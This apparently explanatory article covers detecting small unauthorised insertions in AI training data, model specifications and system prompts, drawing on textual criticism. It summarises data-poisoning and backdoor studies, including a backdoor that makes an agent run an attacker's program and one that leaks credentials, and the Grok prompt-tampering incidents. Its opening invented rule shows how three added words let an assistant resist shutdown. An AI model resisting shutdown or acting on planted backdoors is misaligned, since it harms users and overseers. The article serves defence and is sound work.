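# Detecting small insertions in AI training data, system prompts and model specifications

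## Interpolations, and the documents that shape an AI model

An interpolation is text that someone other than the authorised author has added to a document, by accident or on purpose, and that later readers take for original. The term comes from philology, the study of texts that survive in copies. It also fits the documents that developers use to train and instruct AI models, where a few extra words can turn a rule around. Take an invented rule for an AI assistant:

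> The assistant must not resist an operator's decision to shut it down.

Now add three words:

> The assistant must not, without good reason, resist an operator's decision to shut it down.

The original rule forbids resistance in every case, but the longer version permits it whenever the assistant finds a reason it considers good. The longer version keeps all twelve original words in order and is grammatical, so a reader who had never seen the original would have little reason to question it.

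### Interpolation in copied texts

According to the lexicon entry *Interpolation*, extra words count as an interpolation only if somebody wrote them deliberately, to restore or improve the text. They may still have entered the text by accident. Innocent interpolations usually begin in a margin. A reader writes a gloss, a word or phrase that explains the passage, beside the line or above it, and the next copyist copies it into the body. Copyists did this both deliberately and by accident, as Stemmatology's *Gloss-incorporation* explains. One Greek copy of Paul's second letter to the Corinthians contains words meaning "thus it is found in many copies" in the middle of a sentence. Somebody had evidently written them in the margin to report a variant (one of the differing wordings found at the same place in several copies), and a scribe copied the report as if it were Paul's. An editor's query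 in a draft specification could end up in the final file in much the same way.

Deliberate interpolators change a text to serve a purpose. About three centuries after Ignatius of Antioch wrote his letters, adherents of a later theology expanded them, and the expanded letters circulated under his name. Clarke (2025) describes insertions taken from elsewhere in the same work or from another work, as well as passages written to imitate the original and fit its metre. A sentence copied from another section of the same model specification would match the house style.

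Tarrant (2016), in *Establishing the text 3*, defines interpolations more broadly, as "non-authorial matter that has made its way into a manuscript tradition". This definition suits AI documents better because it leaves out motive. An investigator can often show that the author didn't write certain words long before showing why anyone added them.

Philologists call any surviving copy of a text, complete or partial, a witness, because it can give evidence of what an earlier version contained. Witnesses often disagree. *Adding and Taking Away "without a cause" in Matthew 5:22* concerns a warning from the Sermon on the Mount. In the King James translation, whoever is "angry with his brother without a cause" is in danger of judgment. "Without a cause" translates a single Greek word, and if that word is left out, the verse condemns all anger. Most manuscripts have the word. The best manuscripts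 of the Alexandrian group lack it, according to the textual note in Biblia's *Matthew 5:22*. The note favours the shorter text and suggests that scribes may have added the word to soften an absolute rule, but it leaves open a remote possibility that they skipped it because the next word begins with the same letter. In Codex Sinaiticus, a fourth-century manuscript, the first scribe wrote the verse without the word and a later corrector put it in. The corrector may have been restoring a lost word or adding one that was never in the original.

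The witnesses for a model specification include dated public versions, internal drafts, quotations in other people's work and, less directly, any training material a developer generated from it. An outsider may have only some of these. OpenAI (2025) cautions that the public version of its specification, the Model Spec, may not include every detail.

### From text to behaviour

Developers shape a model with three kinds of document: a training corpus, a model specification and a system prompt. Each affects the model's behaviour through a different process.

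A training corpus is the text a model learns from. In pretraining, the longest stage, the developer runs an enormous corpus, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). What the model learns is spread across those weights, so nobody can simply look up a passage in them. The corpus may also affect how the model behaves. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* sets out the hypothesis that models trained on depictions of AI systems behaving badly may come to behave that way themselves. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, often conversations in which the assistant acts as the developer wants.

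A model specification is a document that states how a model should behave, and developers use it to train or assess models. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The text can reach a model in several ways. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains that the company taught its o-series models the text of its safety specifications directly and trained them to reason about it before answering. More commonly now, a language model turns the specification into training examples. *Claude's new constitution* describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, generates conversations to which the constitution might apply, responses that follow it, rankings of possible responses, and material that teaches the constitution's content.

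*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline. The researchers split the constitution into sections. Claude then invents situations in which a user needs advice on a difficult problem, drafts the user's message, and revises it. It writes a first response under extra instructions that encourage it to follow the constitution. Finally, it rereads the whole exchange with the relevant section of the constitution in view and rewrites the response to fit. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases in tests built on fictional ethical dilemmas, against about 1% with the full pipeline. They removed a whole step and left the constitution's wording unchanged, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a small edit. But it does suggest that an inserted clause would be most dangerous during the rewriting, when Claude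 has the relevant section in view.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt while Claude was generating responses, then deleted the instructions before training on those responses. With the best of these instructions, the misbehaviour rate fell to about 3%, compared with 15% for similar data produced without them. A person could read every example in that training set without seeing the instructions that shaped it.

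A short specification can also be expanded into many training documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) generated varied documents from a short description of a fact, rule or motivation, then mixed them in equal parts with ordinary pretraining text. Its training runs ranged from one million to one billion tokens. If somebody tampered with the short description, the change would presumably reappear across the generated documents in many wordings, and a search for its original wording would miss most of them. *SpecAlign* (2026) offers a framework for generating training data directly from specifications so that developers can adapt a model quickly when a policy changes, but an unnoticed edit to the specification would reach the model just as quickly.

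The wording of a specification can affect what a model learns from its other training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, one citing affordability and the other attachment to America. They trained one copy of a small model on documents discussing each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability specification then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the other endorsed more pro-American political positions. Comparing the fine-tuning data would have revealed no difference, because the copies' training differed only at the previous stage. However, the two specifications differed in their whole rationale, so the experiment shows that a specification can influence a model in this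 way, but not that changing a few words would be enough.

How directly a specification shapes a model varies by developer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is written mainly for Claude and states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written primarily for humans, and acknowledges that training may lag behind it. An inserted sentence could therefore remain in a published specification for some time without affecting any model.

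A system prompt guides a model without any training. It contains instructions from the operator, the company or person deploying the model, which the model reads afresh in each conversation, before the user's messages. (OpenAI divides this role between "system" messages, which only OpenAI writes, and "developer" messages from its customers, and ranks both above the user's.) An edit takes effect at once. In May 2025, for example, an unauthorised change to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok altered its public replies. Deleting an edit removes the instruction from the next conversation. The people affected usually cannot check the prompt for edits, and OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of system and developer messages, and that developers may not know what the system messages contain.

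### What resembles an interpolation

A copying error changes a text without anyone having composed the change. A scribe may skip from one line to a similar one and leave out the words between them, or a script may duplicate a paragraph or cut a file short. Such an error can still reverse a rule, for example by dropping the word "not".

An authorised revision can look like an interpolation. OpenAI lets anyone at the company propose changes to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final updates. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists several changes in the August 2026 update, including a new section on capabilities and limits, and then mentions "a few other small changes and copy edits". Anyone comparing the two versions should expect to find interpolation-sized differences that no announcement describes, and the wording will not show whether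 the right people approved them.

Prompt injection changes none of the three documents. An attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or tool output, hoping the model will follow them. OpenAI gives such text no authority by default. Comparing the system prompt with its approved copy would not reveal the injection, so the investigator needs a log of what the model read.

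Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training procedure. The aim is often a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the review's notation, a training example is a pair (*x*, *y*), an input and the output the model should learn to give. The attacker applies a trigger function *T* to the input and a label-changing function *L* to the output, and the model trains on (*T*(*x*), *L*(*y*)). In some early attacks on language models, *T* only inserted the string "cf".

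Some poisoned data also counts as interpolation. A careful reader could object to a planted document that states a false rule in plain English, but a sentence with "cf" in it carries no message to object to. In what Fendley and colleagues call clean-label attacks, a human judge would even find each poisoned example correctly labelled. Much of what philologists do is judge the sense of a passage, which doesn't help detect data like this.

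The idea of an authorised author also fits a training corpus less well than it fits a specification or a prompt. Millions of strangers wrote the web pages in a corpus, and the developer authorised none of them. Interpolation here has to mean, more loosely, text that somebody added or altered without the knowledge of the people who assembled the corpus.

### Three measures of "small"

One can measure an insertion by the number of words added, their share of the document or corpus, or the number of documents affected. These measures can give very different results for the same edit. The three words in the invented rule make up a fifth of the altered sentence but 0.01% of a 30,000-word specification, and at first they affect one document. If the developer then generates 10,000 training documents from the specification and 200 of them apply the altered rule, the edit affects 2% of the set.

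Poisoning research mainly measures poison by its share of the training data and by the number of poisoned documents. Fendley and colleagues define an attack's efficiency by how much data the attacker must poison for a given effect. Share can mislead when the corpus is huge. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and partner institutes planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which would be 0.00025% of a corpus of 100 million. A small insertion can also be easy to spot, as a single line of gibberish would be. Fendley and colleagues complain that authors use "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up little of the data.

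### The investigator's questions

An investigation goes through five questions. The order matters, since each answer narrows the next search.

1. **Is there a difference?** The investigator aligns the witnesses word by word, which philologists call collation, and lists every place where they disagree. At this stage "addition" is a neutral term. In Stemmatology's *Addition* it means only that some witness has words which the text chosen for comparison lacks, with no judgement about which came first.

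2. **Which version came first?** If the longer wording is older, somebody deleted words and there is no interpolation to find. File dates help but do not decide the question, because a recent copy may preserve an old text.

3. **Where did the change enter?** It may have happened in a draft, in the stored master copy, during the generation of training examples, or at deployment. Copies made from the altered one will normally carry the change, and copies made from its predecessors will not.

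4. **Did it alter the model?** Scribes' copies raise no such question. A specification may have changed after training ended, or in a passage that no training example drew on. Bad behaviour does not prove an insertion either: OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach a model things that contradict an intact specification. The best evidence is a comparison of models trained with and without the words.

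5. **Was it authorised?** This calls for approvals, edit histories or testimony. Where none survive, the investigator may have to report that the words are late and that nobody admits to having written them.

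## How little inserted text can change a model

An investigator who has found an insertion still has to work out whether it could have changed the model. Researchers can test this for training corpora by inserting a known amount of text, training a model on the altered corpus and measuring how its behaviour changes. There is less evidence about edits to prompts, and even less about edits to specifications.

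### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. Developers train larger models on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would have to write more text to poison a larger model. Researchers mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute instead held the number of poisoned documents fixed (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

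The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research recommended for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They trained every combination with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

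The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a short trigger string. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and scored the continuations by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is:

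perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of tokens, and *p*ₜ is the probability that a model assigns to token *t* given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens. Random text has a much higher perplexity than ordinary text, so a working backdoor produces a gap between the two sets of continuations. A gap above 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the researchers counted it as a success.

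The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents. With 250 or 500, the gap exceeded 200 by the end of training at every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack still worked even though this share fell by a factor of more than 20. In Anthropic's chart of the 250-document runs, the smallest model lagged somewhat. Its gap opened last and ended near 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the two largest models.

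Producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour and probably easy to teach. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant. An attacker must also get the documents into the corpus, and the backdoor must survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not put the gibberish backdoor through post-training. When they tested a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, fine-tuning on 2,000 correct examples brought its success rate close to zero.

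### Reaching the corpus and surviving post-training

Researchers took up both of these obstacles in 2026. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on somebody else's web page would end up in a training corpus. The page must carry comments, the comment must survive the extraction of plain text, and the page must then pass the developer's filters:

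P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into a corpus would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. They simulated the comments instead of posting them and tested a single, openly published set of filters, so the rate for another developer's corpus could be quite different.

They then measured the effect of planted opinions, such as a claim that one car maker is better than a rival. A model with 1.3 billion parameters and no poisoned data preferred the favoured name in 52.5% of tests. This rose to 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced these increases from 11.2 and 19.0 percentage points to 2.3 and 2.6. Smaller models kept more of the effect after this.

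A backdoor tested the same year lasted better. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. Post-training used clean data throughout and consisted of fine-tuning, training on preferred responses and reinforcement learning. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

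To get these percentages, Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the malicious command. A model that misbehaved in just 1% of attempts would score above 25%. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it overstates how reliable the backdoor would be in a single conversation. At the lowest dose, 0.0005% of the corpus, the largest model's success rate was still above zero.

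The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish why clean training erased the opinions but left the backdoor. One possible reason is that clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so the model has little opportunity to unlearn its response to it. Larger models are also not always easier to poison. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a simple fine-tuning backdoor that worked reliably at 0.5 billion parameters and was markedly weaker in larger models.

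False statements can also do harm without any trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, but does not say by how much.

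The poisoned medical models could not be identified from their scores on the most popular open benchmarks. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' largest models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining with the poison and 58.3% after pretraining without it. A good benchmark score is therefore no evidence that a corpus is clean.

Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. In a simulation, the check flagged 91.9% of the malicious content (its recall). NYU Langone does not report the check's precision, the share of flagged items that are truly bad, so it is unclear how many true statements the check would also flag. A flagged falsehood could have come from an insertion, an accidental error in the corpus or a hallucination by the model.

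### Changing one concept in a prompt

Edits to a prompt need no training run, so researchers can test many of them. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested edits that add, remove or replace a single concept. One such edit can change several words. For example, replacing "man" with "woman" in a prompt about a man and his son also changes "his" to "her".

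A language model first lists the concepts in a prompt and others that could be there. It then proposes an edit and rewrites the prompt to match. The model under study answers the new prompt, and an automatic rater scores the answer 1 if it shows the effect the researchers were looking for and 0 otherwise. The score of an edit *a* to a prompt *x* is *f*(*M*(*φ*(*x*, *a*))), where *φ* applies the edit, *M* is the model under study and *f* is the rater.

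Kalibhat and colleagues tried this on three tasks, allowing up to four edits in a row:

- **Shorter answers.** The edits had to bring the answer to a how-to question under 50 words. Between 26% and 34% of edit sequences succeeded, depending on the model.
- **Wrong answers in mathematics.** The edits had to produce a mistake while leaving the problem solvable. Between 10% and 23% succeeded.
- **Mismatched pictures.** The edits had to make an image generator depart from its caption. Between 71% and 91% succeeded.

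The researchers then had a language model study earlier edits and write a list of strategies that worked. They call this list a constitution, but it is unrelated to Anthropic's document of that name. With the list as a guide, success rates rose to 49–93% on the first task and 47–87% on the second.

These figures don't estimate the chance that a stray clause in a system prompt will matter. The researchers edited users' requests, not operators' instructions, and they made the edits deliberately to change the outcome, often in sequences. In the mathematics task, the edits also changed the problem itself. The differences between models are more useful to an investigator. Adding irrelevant variables to a problem could cause GPT-5 to fail, but it had little effect on o4-mini or the Gemini 2.5 models. A suspicious clause that is harmless on one model may not be on another, so investigators have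 to test it on the model that ran with the prompt.

### Changing one clause in a specification

The comparable test for a specification is to change one clause and retrain the model. The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues comes close, but it replaced a whole rationale. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) left the specification unchanged and varied the situations it applies to.

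Researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that put two values in conflict, such as doing exactly what a user asks and giving sound business advice. Twelve models answered each request, and a language model scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

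Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five models failed the check on 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly with one another. The researchers traced many of these failures to conflicting principles or ambiguous phrases in the Model Spec.

Whether an answer was found to comply with the specification depended partly on which model judged it. Three language models judged the answers, each with access to the full specification, and any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. Fleiss' kappa is a standard way to correct for agreement that would happen by chance. It is *κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance; the three judges scored 0.42. They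 disagreed, for example, about an answer to a parent who wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet found a violation because leaving out established theories sacrificed accuracy.

Judges can reach different verdicts from the same words, but that doesn't show how much changing the words would matter. An added clause might make no difference to a passage that judges already interpret in several ways, or it might lead them to agree on one interpretation. Researchers could test this inexpensively by giving the same judges the same answers with each version of the specification, then checking whether verdicts differ more between versions than when a judge reads one version twice. This would measure the effect on interpretation, but to measure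 the effect on a trained model, researchers would still have to train on each version several times, because training runs vary even when the data stay the same.

### Count, share and position

The number of poisoned documents and their share of the corpus usually rise together. Separating their effects requires varying the amount of clean data too. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results cannot show which of the two matters.

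Souly and colleagues did separate them, in fine-tuning as well as in pretraining. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German on a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. All three sizes needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach 80% success. The researchers fitted an equation to the results:

success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(*c*^*β*)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset, *β* is the number of poisoned examples and *c* is about 0.9. As *β* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. The size of the dataset has little effect. By this equation, a dataset 100 times larger needs about a sixth more poisoned examples to reach the same 80% success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation.

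*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the number and proportion of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor made an agent leak the user's credentials. It never formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The threshold is many times higher than the 50 to 90 examples that were enough for switching languages. The number needed may stay nearly constant as a dataset grows, but it varies with the behaviour, model and training method.

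The poisoned share of the data still mattered in those runs, because it affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did, and a backdoor that keeps firing without its trigger is much easier to catch. For some attacks, such as Phantom Transfer, success itself depends on the poisoned share.

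The effect of planted opinions seems to depend more on the number of planted tokens than on their share of the training data. Graf and colleagues set their doses by share, but they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the shares can be converted to token counts. A share of 0.01% for their 65-million-parameter model and 0.001% for their 709-million-parameter model both come to between 260,000 and 285,000 planted tokens. Before fine-tuning, these doses shifted preferences by 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively. Ten times the dose shifted them by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Other pairs match less well, and the models differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

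Researchers who study damage to a model's general quality usually measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, followed an approximate power law, Δ ≈ *Cε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Standard theory predicts *a* = 2, so that halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter, but the measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than backdoor researchers do. They also compared models at matched amounts of training, so the amount of poisoned data rose with its share, and the law doesn't show whether the damage depends on the amount or the share.

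The position of the poisoned examples in the training order also matters. In fine-tuning tests on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues found that poison worked best when they spread it evenly through the data. When they put it all at the beginning, the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor, and almost none of it remained after 100,000 of them. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the beginning of training but not at the end, where 100 or more worked well. The researchers have no good explanation for this difference. Poison at the end also had much less effect when they reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) as training went on. To judge whether a planted document could have affected a model, an investigator therefore needs a record of when the model trained on it.

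## Keeping records that expose an unauthorised change

Once the record is gone, nobody can reconstruct the order in which a model was trained on its documents, or much else that an investigator would like to know. Before anyone tampers with the text, a developer therefore has to store a copy of every approved version, set up a way to tell whether a copy has changed, and keep a history of who changed it.

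Philologists rarely have such records. The nearest equivalent may be the work of the Masoretes, medieval Jewish scholars who noted the number of verses at the end of each book of the Hebrew Bible. Counting the verses in a copy would reveal a dropped verse, but not three words added to an existing one.

### Hashes and hash trees

A cryptographic hash function is a far stricter check than a verse count. It calculates a short string, called a hash, from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

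A developer can hash the approved specification and store the hash where people who edit the specification cannot change it. Anyone who later hashes a copy and gets the same result can be confident that the copy is identical to the approved file. A different result shows only that something changed. Inserting "without good reason" into the invented shutdown rule would change the hash, but so would a script that altered the line endings. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, so the developer has to keep the approved text as well. A match also doesn't show that the text was sound when the developer first hashed it, and if an intruder replaces both the file and the stored hash, the altered file will pass the check.

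One hash over a whole corpus would reveal a change without indicating which of a billion documents to look at. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves this. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the root. Here is an invented tree over eight documents, with each hash shortened to four characters and the changed ones in bold:

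| Documents covered | Stored at approval | Recalculated later |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 (root) | c41f | **08ae** |
| 1–4, 5–8 | 7b20, e95d | 7b20, **33c6** |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 19fa, d06c, 5e71, a248 | 19fa, d06c, **b80d**, a248 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6a13, c9e2, 04b7, 8fd5, 71ac, 3d98, e650, b21f | 6a13, c9e2, 04b7, 8fd5, 71ac, **97e4**, e650, b21f |

The roots differ, so the corpus has changed. The hashes for documents 1–4 match, so the investigator can ignore that half. In the other half, the hashes for documents 7–8 match but those for 5–6 do not. Of those two documents, only document 6 has a new hash. Each step halves the search, so finding one altered document among a billion takes about 30 steps. Recalculating the tree still means reading the whole corpus once, but two organisations that each hold a tree can find the difference by exchanging about 60 hashes.

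A developer could also publish the root and keep the corpus private. To prove later that document 6 was in the corpus, the developer would hand over that document and three hashes (for document 5, documents 7–8 and documents 1–4), and an outsider could recalculate the root from them.

If each document's position in the tree depends on its position in the list, inserting a new document in third place shifts all the later ones, and their part of the tree changes even though their text has not. Developers can avoid this by placing each document according to a fixed identifier. They also need new hashes after each processing step, because filtering and reformatting deliberately change documents.

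### Signatures, logs and a second reader

A valid digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed this exact file. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. The signature doesn't show that the signer read the file, or that nobody had stolen the key.

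A signature on an already altered file certifies the alteration. Suppose someone adds three words to a draft specification on Monday and the head of policy signs it on Tuesday. The altered file will pass every later signature check, while the clean draft from the week before will fail.

An append-only log is a list of changes to which people can add entries but from which they cannot remove any. To make tampering visible, the software includes the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

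*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Anyone who rewrites entry 40 changes the hash of every entry after it. The log's operator could recalculate all those hashes, so the protection depends on outsiders keeping copies of recent ones. With such a copy, an investigator can show that the earlier entries existed by a certain date and that nobody has rewritten them since. The log has no record of an edit that someone made directly on a server without logging it.

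Review by a second person is the only one of these measures in which someone considers what the words mean. The approval record shows that another account accepted the change, but not that its owner read every line. To enforce review, the deployment system should store the hash of the approved text, compare it with the hash of the text about to go live, and stop if they differ. Otherwise an employee with access to the server can skip the reviewer.

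### Official guidance on training data

Cybersecurity agencies recommend most of these records for training data. *AI Data Security* (2025), by NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises developers to hash their data, sign the original version, and have anyone who revises the data sign the revision. This applies to pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment data. The agencies also recommend a signed, append-only record of changes. They say software should check the database's certificate at the start of each training run, and if the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. The agencies accept that developers may have to delete old material, which an append-only record makes awkward.

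Two other pieces of advice in the 2025 guidance help less against small insertions. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. This is a weak defence unless the clean data comes after the poison, given the near-constant threshold that Souly and colleagues found. The agencies also suggest that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from drift (a slow shift in the data the model receives), while abrupt ones point to an attack. A backdoor may cause neither kind of change, as Hu and colleagues' benchmark scores showed.

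Agencies in eight countries issued broader advice on AI supply chains in March 2026, expanding an earlier Australian publication. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) adds a section on quarantine. It advises organisations to hold outside data on isolated systems, scan it automatically for poisoning and other malicious content, and only then move it to their own repositories. According to the edition of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), hashes and signatures verify data against its source but cannot reveal changes made before publication. More robust methods, which would show every change since a dataset's creation, were still in development.

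In the United States, the standards agency NIST is drafting detailed security controls that will cover training data. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and, in January 2026, an outline for one of five planned uses. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) because a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

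### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

A system prompt is much easier to protect than a corpus because it is short and a company can compare the live copy with the approved one as often as it likes. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's existing review process to change Grok's prompt.

According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on the social network X at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said this broke its policies and that whoever did it "circumvented" the existing review process. California keeps daylight time in May, so the stated time, read literally, would be 4:15 AM there. Logs avoid this ambiguity by using a single worldwide time.

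Users noticed because Grok's replies had nothing to do with their questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) recounts that when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then began discussing attacks on white farmers in South Africa. Another user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long reply on the same subject. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The off-topic replies continued for a few hours. X then seems to have deleted them systematically, which left screenshots as the main public record.

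In the statement, issued the next day, xAI promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site that hosts code and keeps a history of each change, so that the public could review every edit.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

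The second remedy addresses the cause. If the deployment system had refused any prompt without a recorded approval, the edit could not have gone live. The monitoring team would act only after users had seen bad answers, and it might not notice an edit that affected one reply in ten thousand for a long time.

The company did not disclose the details an investigator would most want: who made the change, what words they inserted and how they obtained such access to the prompt unnoticed. *Manipulation of the system prompt*, from the German technology site heise, pointed out the last of these omissions. Grok blamed "some rogue employee", but a chatbot's account of changes to its own prompt cannot replace a log of them.

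### What xAI has published since

The published prompts did not help reconstruct the May incident. When heise examined the versions on GitHub, it found mostly technical instructions and no sign of political steering.

At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some code that its Grok bot on X depended on, and the bot began to post antisemitic replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that the change was live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers found the lines responsible by removing lines from the bot's instructions in a series of experiments. One of the responsible lines described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

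The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that that line had never appeared in the published prompts. Two days before xAI gave its explanation, he had relied on the public repository and made a reasonable but wrong guess, picking a different line, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Willison attributed the omission to a manual process for updating the repository and urged xAI to publish each new prompt automatically.

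The July fault also raises the question of what to hash. The company fixed it by removing "deprecated code", so the offending lines probably came from an old part of the program and not from the current prompt file. In that case, a check on the prompt file alone would have found nothing wrong. The developer therefore has to log the complete text that reaches the model. Some of that text changes with every conversation (in late 2024 Grok's prompt began with the user's name and location), and a single hash of the whole text would change with it, so the fixed parts need separate hashes.

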